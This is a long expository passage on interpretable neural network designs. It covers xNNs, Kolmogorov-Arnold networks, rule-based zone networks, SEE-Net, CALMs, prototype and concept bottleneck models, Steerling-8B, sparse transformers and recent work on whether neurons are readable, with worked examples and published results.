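In a second simulation, the outcome was e^(*x*₁) × sin(*x*₂) plus noise, a function no xNN can represent exactly. The trained network's squared error was still only 0.0122, close to the minimum possible 0.01. It used two curves, one over −0.43*x*₁ + 0.33*x*₂ and the other over 0.46*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂.

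Anyone can plot these curves and calculate a prediction from them, but no one would recognize an exponential multiplied by a sine wave in them. Training compares only the model's output with the data, and between −1 and 1 many different formulas give almost the same output. Of these, the network can represent only sums of curves. Outside that range, the formulas give different outputs. The subnetworks' nodes level off for large inputs, while e^(*x*₁) keeps growing, so the model would be badly wrong at *x*₁ = 5.

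Vaughan and colleagues distinguish explainability, the ability to see how a model computes its predictions, from recoverability, the ability to recover the process that generated the data. They warn that with real data the user never knows how much of that process a model has recovered. A bank can therefore use an xNN's curves to explain a credit score, but it needs other evidence before treating them as facts about how borrowers behave. Vaughan and colleagues add that recovery is not always desirable, since a sum of a few curves may be easier to understand than a very complicated true process.

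### Sparsity, orthogonality and smoothness

In *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) argue that the original xNN is only partly explainable. Its combinations can overlap so much that readers cannot separate their effects, and its curves can be jagged. They add three constraints.

For sparsity, Yang and colleagues keep the two L1 penalties but give every curve an average of zero and the same overall spread. Otherwise, a network could halve a *c* and double the height of its curve, which would lower the penalty without changing any prediction. With the curves on the same scale, the size of *c* measures how important a curve is. Because training tends to leave small weights instead of exact zeros, they rank the curves, keep the top ones that make up 95% or 99% of the total importance, and refit those.

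Orthogonality requires that multiplying any two lists of weights item by item and adding the results gives zero. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet this requirement because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, but (2, 1) and (2, −1) don't, because 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. This rules out the alternative way of writing *x*₃*x*₄. Yang and colleagues prove that the constraint makes the whole decomposition unique if at most one curve is a straight line and no two parabolas have the same coefficient. The second condition is necessary because *x*₁² + *x*₂² also equals ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², and both versions satisfy the constraint.

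Smoothness adds a penalty for sharp changes in a curve's slope, much like the curvature penalty for splines.

In a simulation with four true curves, the original xNN split a sine wave between two similar subnetworks, while the constrained version recovered all four curves. Yang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of both xNNs on six artificial processes with that of an ordinary network with hidden layers of 100 and 60 nodes. The table gives the average squared error for samples of 10,000 cases. Noise alone accounts for about 1.000 of this error.

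| Process | Constrained xNN | Original xNN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves over orthogonal combinations | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 |
| Three curves over overlapping combinations | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| Exponential of a function of products | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 |
| Product of two features and a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 |
| Linear terms plus a ratio | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 |
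| Sine wave times an exponential | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 |

All three networks did well, even on the last four processes, which are not sums of curves. The comparison slightly favours the xNNs, because Yang and colleagues tuned the penalties for each dataset but used a single design for the ordinary network. The constraints can hurt performance, as in the last row, where the original xNN was much closer to the minimum. Yang and colleagues suggest that strict orthogonality may be too restrictive and that approximate orthogonality might work better.

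The real data came from LendingClub, an American online lender, and covered about seven million loan applications. The task was to predict whether the company had approved each one.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.990 |
| Random forest | 0.988 |
| Constrained xNN | 0.984 |
| Original xNN | 0.983 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 |

The constrained xNN recovered most of the accuracy that logistic regression lost. But each of its weighted combinations had reduced to practically a single feature, so it had become an ordinary additive model in which the risk score's curve was the most important. This example therefore gives no evidence that weighted combinations help with real data. A year later, the same three researchers introduced GAMI-Net, which uses single features and named pairs instead.

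Orthogonal weights also do not prevent concurvity between related features. If one curve uses only age and another only years of employment, their weights are orthogonal, but the features are still correlated because older people have usually worked longer. A combination may also be hard to interpret because few people have any intuition for 0.46 times one feature plus 0.34 times another.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

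An xNN applies a curve to each combination once. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, can repeat the process over several layers. Every connection in a KAN has its own learned curve, and the nodes only sum their inputs. The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from sums and functions of one variable.

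With ten features and no hidden layer, a KAN is an additive model with ten curves. Adding a hidden layer of five nodes raises the number to 55, and a second layer of the same size raises it to 80. A reader can sometimes recover a formula from a small KAN. For positive numbers, *x*₁*x*₂ = exp(log *x*₁ + log *x*₂), so a KAN can represent a product with two logarithms and an exponential, and a reader who recognises the three curves can write down the formula.

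Stacking layers makes this much harder. A curve in the second layer takes the sum of ten first-layer curves as its input, so its horizontal axis has no name or unit. The next layer then adds up these second-layer curves. To follow the effect of age, a reader has to trace it through all five nodes in each hidden layer, even though each of the 80 graphs is easy to view on its own.

KANs are not generally more accurate than ordinary networks either. In *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024), Yu, Yu and Wang compared the two with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation. The ordinary networks usually did better on tables, images, text and sound, while KANs did better at representing mathematical formulas. Most of that advantage came from the splines that KANs use as curves, and ordinary networks given splines matched or beat KANs on formulas.

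### Zones chosen by rules

UMNAI's design handles interactions by using different formulas for different parts of the data. *Architecture for an Explainable Neural Network* (Dalli and Pirrone, 2021) describes a network with two halves that both receive the features. One half, the conditional network, finds the zone a case belongs to.

1. Its first layer tests single thresholds, such as *x* > 20, and outputs 1 for true and 0 for false.
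2. Its second layer combines tests, for example *x* > 20 and *y* ≤ 15.
3. Its third layer outputs a switch for each zone, which is 1 if the zone applies and 0 if it does not.

The prediction network computes extra features such as *x*² and *xy*, then uses them in a linear formula for each zone. The final layer multiplies each formula's value by its switch, so only the value for the correct zone remains. If the outcome is yes or no, a logistic function turns that value into a probability.

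In a later patent, Dalli and Pirrone give an example with four zones but leave the coefficients as symbols. The coefficients below are invented, and the values are for *x* = 24 and *y* = 10.

| Zone | Formula | Value | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 10 | −1 + 0.05*x* + 0.02*y* + 0.001*xy* | 0.64 | 0 |
| 10 < *x* ≤ 20 | −1.5 + 0.006*xy* | −0.06 | 0 |
| *x* > 20 and *y* ≤ 15 | −2 + 0.005*x*² − 0.01*y*² | −0.12 | 1 |
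| *x* > 20 and *y* > 15 | 1 − 0.1*y* | 0.00 | 0 |

The output is −0.12 in log-odds, which is a probability of 0.47. The complete explanation is the rule for the third zone and three contributions: −2 from the constant, +2.88 from *x*² and −1 from *y*². Such a model is a white box on the inventors' scale.

Predictions can jump at the edge of a zone, because neighbouring formulas need not give the same value there. With *x* still at 24, the probability is 0.20 when *y* is exactly 15 and 0.38 when *y* is slightly higher, even though it falls as *y* rises within both zones. A reviewer therefore has to check the boundaries as well as the formulas.

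A clustering or partitioning program can produce the rules by finding groups of similar cases, and the software then fits a linear formula to each group. Further training can refine the coefficients and, if the user allows it, the boundaries. People can also write rules and lock them so that training cannot change them, which would suit a lender whose policy sets a fixed limit.

Further training can also make the model harder to read. The example's sparse form leaves out unused terms and needs only 11 coefficients. Its dense form gives every zone all six possible terms, for 24 coefficients in total, and sets the unused ones to zero. The two forms make the same predictions at first, but Dalli and Pirrone note that training the dense form can make every zero coefficient nonzero. An analyst who wants short formulas should train the sparse form.

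The number of zones matters even more, since four zones with two features are far easier to check than 400 zones with 30 features. Dalli and Pirrone expect complex data to need more zones. They also allow zones to overlap, and the model then needs another rule for choosing or combining the answers.

Dalli and Pirrone claim that the network is fully interpretable with no loss of accuracy or speed. They mention "initial experimental results" but give no figures and name no datasets. They also cite research in which wide networks outperformed deeper ones, but that research concerned image networks without rule-based zones. UMNAI has made similar claims for its commercial software, and a web search found no published test of them. Dalli and Pirrone's claim to have the first fully white-box neural network is also doubtful, since their patent describes the earlier xNN. Until someone publishes a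 comparison, a buyer should ask for the network's results on held-out data alongside those of a boosting machine and an ordinary neural network.

### Why ordinary networks have too many zones

Ordinary neural networks can also consist of linear formulas in separate zones. Many use ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Seo and Li (2024) point out in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* that this makes the whole network piecewise linear. As long as the same nodes have positive totals, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so a single linear formula describes it.

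A ReLU network can have too many zones to read. With two features, each node in the first layer switches on at a straight line, and 100 lines can divide a plane into as many as 5,051 zones. With ten features, 100 nodes can create about 19 trillion. Most would contain no real cases, but the occupied ones could still be far too many. The boundaries are also hard to read, because each depends on a weighted sum of all the features instead of a threshold on one. Unlike UMNAI's formulas, though, a ReLU network's formulas always meet at the boundaries, so its output never jumps.

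Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, let the formula change gradually from case to case. In the simplest version,

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + θ_k(*x*)*h*_k(*x*)

For tabular data, each *h* is usually just a feature, and each θ is its weight. A neural network calculates new weights for every case, so income might have a weight of 0.4 for one applicant and 0.1 for another.

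Without further restriction, this form would explain nothing, because the network could reproduce any prediction by giving the first feature a weight of *f*(*x*)/*h*₁(*x*) and all the others zero. Training therefore penalizes different weights for similar cases. Dalli and Pirrone object that such a network explains individual predictions but provides no readable model of the whole network. The objection is sound, since the reader can see the weights for one applicant but not how the network computed them.

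### SEE-Net: using a deep network as a guide

SEE-Net also uses several linear models but keeps their number small. Its final model first computes the probability that a case belongs to each of a few groups, using a method like logistic regression. It then averages the groups' linear predictions, weighted by these probabilities. If a case has a 95% chance of belonging to a group that predicts 0.2 and a 5% chance of belonging to one that predicts 0.8, the result is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23.

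Choosing good groups is the hard part, because the data do not label them. Seo and Li use a deep network as a guide.

1. They train the deep network together with the linear models. The software clusters the outputs of each hidden layer, and a trainable gate merges the resulting combinations into a few groups.
2. They then train the simple group-finder to imitate the deep network's groups. At the same time they refit the linear models to the known outcomes.
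3. They discard the deep network and use the simple model to make predictions.

The table shows AUROCs on held-out cases for the final model, logistic regression, and a version of the model that keeps the deep network to assign the groups. Seo and Li did not run logistic regression on the two sets of colour photographs.

| Task | Logistic regression | SEE-Net | Deep network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
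| Survival with melanoma | 0.739 | 0.761 | 0.720 |
| Parkinson's disease from voice recordings | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Photographs of flowers | – | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | – | 0.775 | 0.859 |

On the two medical tasks, the gains over logistic regression were small enough to be due to chance. Discarding the deep network greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Seo and Li had trouble finding simple features for the linear models.

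The image models still depend on part of the deep network. The final model for digits takes some of its inputs from the network's first layer, and the model for flowers takes some from the second. Their formulas are short, but a reader needs to know what those inputs represent. Every part of the formula refers to a named feature only in the models for the medical tables, which take the original features as inputs. One of those tables has 753 features extracted from speech, and their names may mean little to most readers.

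### Several curves for one feature

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) combines zones with the curves of an additive model. Its conditionally additive local models (CALMs) can give a feature several curves, and simple rules on the other features determine which curve applies.

The invented bicycle data from the discussion of interactions can illustrate this. Average rentals on working days were 400 at 8 am and 200 at 2 pm, while on days off they were 100 and 300. A CALM can start from the overall average of 250 and use two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. The working-day curve adds 150 at 8 am and subtracts 50 at 2 pm, while the day-off curve subtracts 150 and adds 50. The model then predicts all four averages correctly without needing a heat map.

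Each feature has its own zones. If three features have two curves each, the model contains six curves but can combine them in eight ways. A design with one set of zones for all features, such as UMNAI's, might need eight zones with three effects in each.

Training uses a black box, but only to find the zones.

1. The software trains a black box, by default a set of boosted trees called XGBoost.
2. For each feature that seems to interact strongly, it looks for rules that divide the data into zones where the feature has nearly the same effect on every case. With the default settings, a feature can have at most four zones.
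3. It keeps a set of rules only if they help a sum of curves reproduce the black box's predictions.
4. It fits the final curves to the real outcomes and drops the black box.

A CALM therefore cannot find an interaction that the black box missed.

The researchers compared CALMs with other models on 24 datasets, counting a difference only when it exceeded the variation between test runs.

| Compared with | CALM better | About equal | CALM worse |
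|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine without pairs | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Boosting machine with pairs | 1 | 12 | 11 |

XGBoost beat CALM on 15 of the 24. CALMs are thus a safe improvement on single curves, but pairs are often more accurate. But CALMs leave less to read, since they added about eight curves on average, while the boosting machine added about 15 heat maps.

Which form works better depends on how the features interact. In one artificial dataset, the effect of a feature switched abruptly depending on the signs of two others. The CALM explained 99% of the variance, compared with 71% for the model with pairs. When two features interacted smoothly, the model with pairs did slightly better, explaining 97% against the CALM's 96%.

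CALM graphs must also be read carefully, because changing one feature can switch the curve used for another. In a model of real bicycle rental data, the curves for temperature and year changed between 6 am and 7 am. Moving a case across that boundary added between 36 and 334 predicted rentals that the curve for hour did not show. The software marks such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump. A feature that interacts with many others can have several of these lines.

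In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects bicycle rentals. They got only 54% right with CALM curves and 34% with heat maps. The researchers did not balance the order in which participants saw the two formats, so practice could account for part of the difference.

The researchers also fitted each model five times to different portions of the data. In all five fits, 71% of the features appeared in the same positions in the rules. Analysts should therefore check whether a rule reappears in repeated fits before drawing conclusions from it.

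### Fitting the data or copying a black box

The xNN of Vaughan and colleagues can also serve as a surrogate for a black box, and Dalli and Pirrone describe a similar use for their design. Their software feeds real, altered or artificial cases to the black box and records its predictions. It then divides the cases into zones, fits a linear formula in each and stores the result as rules.

An organisation has a white-box estimator if it uses the copy to make decisions, but not if it uses the copy only to explain the black box's decisions. Suppose a lender refuses any applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 0.35, and for one applicant the black box predicts 0.40 and the copy predicts 0.30. If the lender uses the black box's prediction, it refuses the loan, but the copy supplies reasons for an approval. If it uses the copy's prediction instead, it approves the loan, and the copy's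 reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

| Use | Training target | Model that makes decisions | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting directly | Real outcomes | Readable model | Accuracy on held-out outcomes |
| Copying to replace | Black box's predictions | Readable copy | Accuracy on held-out outcomes |
| Copying to describe | Black box's predictions | Black box | Agreement with the black box |

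Once a copy has replaced the black box, a disagreement between the two no longer makes the explanation wrong, and matters only if it makes the predictions less accurate. A lender that makes this replacement should therefore test the copy on loans with known outcomes, because a copy that agrees closely with a poor model is also poor.

Copying a black box can have advantages over fitting a model directly to the data. The black box can label as many extra cases as the analyst wants, and Dalli and Pirrone argue that its predictions may contain less noise than the original data. But the copy may also reproduce the black box's mistakes. Artificial cases can make this worse, since a black box may make strange predictions for records unlike any in its training data, and the copy may use some of its few curves or zones to imitate those predictions.

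Dalli and Pirrone write in their patent that the extracted model can match the original in accuracy, but elsewhere in it they call the match "approximate or perfect". Vaughan and colleagues left it to later research to determine how much accuracy is lost when an xNN is used as a surrogate. SEE-Net and CALM avoid part of the problem by fitting their final formulas to real outcomes, so the black box affects only how they divide the cases. An analyst with enough data can also fit the readable model directly and keep the copy of the black box only if it predicts held-out outcomes better.

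## Transparent designs for images and text

Additive models and rule-based zones depend on features that already mean something, such as age or income, but photographs do not come with such features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and an additive model would need a curve for each one. Nobody could interpret the curve for the amount of red at row 40, column 80, because that spot shows a bird's wing in one photograph and sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly also changes most of the numbers, even though the bird is the same.

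Individual words are easier to interpret than individual pixels, but additive models do not work much better on text than on images. A model with one weight per word can learn that "dull" lowers a film review's score, but it subtracts the same amount for "dull" in "never dull". Adding weights for pairs of words could fix that phrase, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and many meanings depend on more than two words.

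A transparent design for images or text therefore has to learn its own readable units, such as a beak, a bone spur or a topic, before it can combine them. The combining step can be a short sum that is easy to follow. An ordinary deep network usually handles everything before that step, so most of these designs are grey boxes in which only the final stage is readable.

### Comparing images with stored examples

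Prototype networks classify an image by its resemblance to examples from the training data. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2018.

1. A deep network divides the photograph into a coarse grid, typically seven cells by seven, and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, such as the crest of a particular cardinal.
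3. For each prototype, it keeps the closest cell and converts the squared distance *d*² into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

Suppose a new photograph matches the cardinal's crest with *d*² = 0.1 and its beak with *d*² = 1. With ε at 0.0001, the similarities are 2.40 and 0.69. If the weights are 1.2 and 1.0, the score for "cardinal" is 2.88 + 0.69 = 3.57. The reader can compare the two training patches with the matching parts of the new photograph, and can see from the two terms in the sum that the crest counted for more.

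The prototypes can take any values at first during training. The software then replaces each one with the nearest real image patch from the same class, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. On photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species, this design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same deep network without prototypes.

Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, compare whole images instead of parts. Their model, xDNN, measures similarity as

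*S* = 1/(1 + *d*²/σ²)

where *d* is the distance to a prototype and σ is the spread of the images around it. An image half a spread away scores 0.8, and one a full spread away scores 0.5. The model gives the new image the class of its most similar prototype, which amounts to a rule such as "IF the image resembles prototype 1 OR prototype 2, THEN it is a night scene". It chooses prototypes by going through each class one image at a time. An image becomes a new prototype if it is more typical of its class than every existing prototype, or less typical than all of them.

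Angelov and Soares tested xDNN on 4,656 road photographs in seven classes, such as night, snow and tunnel. It classified 99.59% correctly, compared with 99.51% for VGG-16, an ordinary deep network. Each test held out a fifth of the photographs, so the difference is less than one image per test. Training took about four seconds instead of 14 minutes, and merging neighbouring prototypes of the same class left only 27 groups to look at.

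The speed depends on VGG-16, however. xDNN uses a copy that other researchers had already trained to turn each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and it measures all distances between those numbers. A user can see which stored photograph was closest but not what made it close. The photograph can also mislead, because the update formula moves a prototype's numbers towards each new image assigned to it, while the user still sees the original photograph. After many updates, the model compares new images with something closer to an average of those images.

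### Similar to the network, but not to a person

When the network matches two crests, it may be responding to the colour red or a blurred background, although a reader will assume that it matched them because they are crests. In 2021, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues added noise to images that was too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched prototypes to parts of the bird that looked nothing like them. Ordinary JPEG compression, which barely changes how a photograph looks, could also distort the similarity scores. A hospital that compresses its scans differently from the one that supplied the training data could therefore have this problem even if nobody attacks the model.

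Studies with people support this. In 2022, Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge ProtoPNet's matches, and the participants' ratings often differed from the network's. The explanations also tended to convince people even when the prediction was wrong. A pair of pictures is persuasive partly because viewers come up with their own reason for the match.

One repair is to describe each match more fully. Nauta and colleagues changed the hue, texture, shape or contrast of an image and measured how much its similarity to a prototype fell. They could then add a post-hoc explanation of the unreadable part of the model, such as "this crest, mainly because of its colour". PIP-Net, a later design by Nauta's group, changes the training instead. It shows the network two altered versions of the same patch, for example with different brightness, and rewards it for assigning both to the same prototype,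 so the network learns to ignore those changes, as people do. This training covers only the kinds of change its designers thought of, so users should still alter some images and check that the matches stay sensible.

### Predicting named concepts first

In concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2020, a deep network scores an image on a fixed list of named concepts, and a second, usually simple model predicts the label from those scores alone. Training requires the correct concepts as well as the correct label for each image. A person who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the prediction changes accordingly.

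For example, a hypothetical model uses knee X-rays to estimate the probability that a patient needs to see a specialist. It gives a low score to joint space narrowing, but a doctor sees that the space is clearly narrowed and changes the score to 1.

| Part of the model | Weight | Network's score | Contribution | Corrected score | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −3.0 | – | −3.0 |
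| Narrowed joint space | 3.0 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| Bone spurs | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Hardened bone | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.7 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Total (log-odds) | | | 0.1 | | 2.5 |
| Probability | | | 0.52 | | 0.92 |

The doctor only needed to know what a narrowed joint looks like, not how the network processes X-rays. With a prototype network, the doctor could reject a bad match but would have no obvious value to replace it with.

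Koh and colleagues tested the idea on real knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts. The bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per patient then reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network at identifying bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The ordinary network misclassified about 18% of photographs, while the bottleneck model misclassified about 20% when the researchers trained its two halves together and about 24% when they trained them separately.

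### Leaking concepts

Training the halves together may be more accurate because of what researchers call leakage, where a concept score, a number between 0 and 1, carries more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose the network learns to score bone spurs at 0.90 in moderate cases and 0.99 in severe ones. Anyone reading the scores would conclude both times that spurs are present, but a weight of 20 turns the difference of 0.09 into 1.8 on the log-odds scale. The label then depends on severity, which is not on the list of concepts.

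In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits to show that a concept can carry information its name doesn't describe. Their model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to predict whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts are false for every other digit, so they should be useless for those digits, yet the model did well above chance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's arithmetic would correctly show how much the concept contributed, but the name "sports" would describe the concept incompletely.

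Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. In the bone-spur example, a doctor who changes 0.90 to 1.00 only to confirm that the spurs are present raises the log-odds by 2.0, as if the case were severe.

The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the extra decimals. Another is to train the second model on the true concepts, so it never learns to use a hidden code. Both reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters, as the results for birds suggest. A third approach adds an unnamed channel for whatever the list misses and penalizes any overlap with the named concepts. The named scores are then less likely to carry hidden information, but every prediction depends partly on a channel that nobody can interpret.

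None of these repairs shows how the network produces the scores. If a bottleneck model detects bone spurs in a healthy knee, the doctor can overrule it but cannot find out from the model what led to the error.

### A language model with a layer of concepts

The American company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, an ordinary model computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarises the context, and turns it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

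*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a direction, which is a learned list of numbers as long as *h*, and an activation between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the direction to add. The residual is the rest of *h*. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each token's score also splits exactly into a part from each concept and a part from the residual.

As an invented example, suppose the score for the token "goal" is 6.0. The named concepts "football" and "live commentary" might contribute 2.4 and 1.1, the unnamed concepts 1.8, and the residual 0.7. The model can produce such a breakdown for any token it generates.

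A concept bottleneck needs labelled concepts, and no one could label a trillion tokens by hand. Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest. The labels apply to passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, so they don't show which word expresses the concept. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

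1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

where each *k* is the concept's activation at one token. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three parts would add up exactly to *h* even if every concept had the wrong name. How useful the split is depends on how much of the prediction goes through the concepts and whether their names fit.

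Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the scores, measured by size. This figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones three to one. In the "goal" example, concepts also account for 88%, but named concepts account for only 58%.

The evidence on concept names is mixed. In a blind test, people rated how well labels fitted a group of characteristic words, giving the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. This result supports the list of concepts, but not the way the model uses it. To check the model, a second language model compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept makes more likely, and rated the match at 3.77 out of 5 on average.

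A stronger test is to turn a concept up and see whether the text changes. After the main training run, about one concept in three never activated, however far the researchers turned it up. They added a short training stage to teach the model to respond when a concept was turned up. The average score for expressing the intended concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for quality from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt had earlier produced less of it (0.91) but much better text (1.59).

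Leakage remains possible. For most of the training, the software replaced some of the model's concept activations with the true labels, partly to prevent leakage, but it phased this out towards the end because true labels are not available when the model is in use. From then on, training the model to predict text well could push extra information into the named concepts. The LessWrong post *Steerling-8B* raises the related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts do not drive its decisions.

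Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer that computes the hidden state holds about 96% of the parameters, and it is as opaque as in any other language model. (A transformer is the standard network for text, in which each position gathers information from other positions.) If Steerling activates "football" in a text about chess, the list of contributions shows the mistake but not its cause.

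### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size. The scores are averages over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
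| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models were trained with two to 16 times as much computing power, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. LLaDA is the closest match in design, because it also learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It leads by 10 points before instruction training and by 21 afterwards. These models were all released between 2023 and early 2025, and the best current models are far more capable.

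A fairer test comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the concept layer on the same data. The layer made these models slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement with size looks steeper than it should, because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models suffer most. A forecast from the small models put Steerling's prediction error at 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72. The layer's effect is therefore plausibly small at eight billion parameters, but only a comparison with a model of the same size without the layer could confirm it.

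Those figures show a small loss of capability, but they are for a model that keeps its residual and is therefore only partly transparent. Removing the residual would send every prediction through the concepts, named or unnamed. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but capability fell so much that they kept the residual.

Guide Labs has offered the model since 3 June 2026 through a platform called Clarity, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as an invitation-only research preview. The platform traces an output to concepts, to the prompt and to training data. For training data, it finds passages that resemble the output, but resemblance does not show that the model learned the output from them.

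### Networks with most connections removed

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the inside of a language model readable by training weight-sparse transformers, which have very few connections. After each training step, the software sets all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand stays nonzero. Each node then exchanges information with only a few others, so a person has a better chance of following what it does.

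To find the part of the network that performs a task, the researchers trained a mask to select jointly which nodes to keep. The training balanced task performance against the number of nodes kept, and each deleted node's output was replaced with its average. One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects a quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text. Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

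These circuits come much closer to a white-box estimator than Steerling's list of concepts, because a reader can follow the computation from input to output. But they cover only simple tasks, such as closing quotation marks, which make up very little of what even a small language model does. The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now the method is useful for studying how networks compute, but not for building a competitive product.

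### "White-box" transformers

Some networks have "white-box" in their name for a different reason. CRATE, which Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced in 2023 mainly for images, is a transformer whose layers follow from a mathematical objective. If *Z* is the set of number lists that describe the patches of an image, each layer tries to increase

*R*(*Z*) − *R*_c(*Z*) − λ × (number of nonzero entries in *Z*)

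*R*(*Z*) is roughly the number of bits needed to describe all the lists together. *R*_c(*Z*) is the number needed to describe them using a few learned groups of directions. A high value means that the lists vary widely overall but fit neatly into the groups, with few nonzero entries. Each layer takes one step to fit the lists to the groups and another to set small entries to zero.

CRATE is therefore white-box in its derivation, since an engineer can explain why every layer has its form, which is not true of an ordinary transformer. But the trained network is about as hard to interpret as any other, because its layers contain millions of learned weights and the objective doesn't name the groups it learns. If someone asks why CRATE classified a photograph as a husky, the derivation explains only that each layer compressed the image, which is equally true of every other photograph.

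### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

These designs all assume that nobody can read an ordinary network directly. In 2023 most researchers agreed, and Anthropic (2023) gave the standard reason, which is that many neurons (single nodes inside a network) respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's activity into a larger number of cleaner features. Guide Labs uses the same argument to justify its product. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* took random neurons from three open models, listed the tokens that each one made more likely, and found no clear pattern.

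Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, which became a standard example of this kind of mixing. He now argues that researchers, including himself, misread such examples. Counting positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

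Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the end result would call these inputs unrelated. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

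In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description was harder. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most the method could repair. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons do mix unrelated functions.

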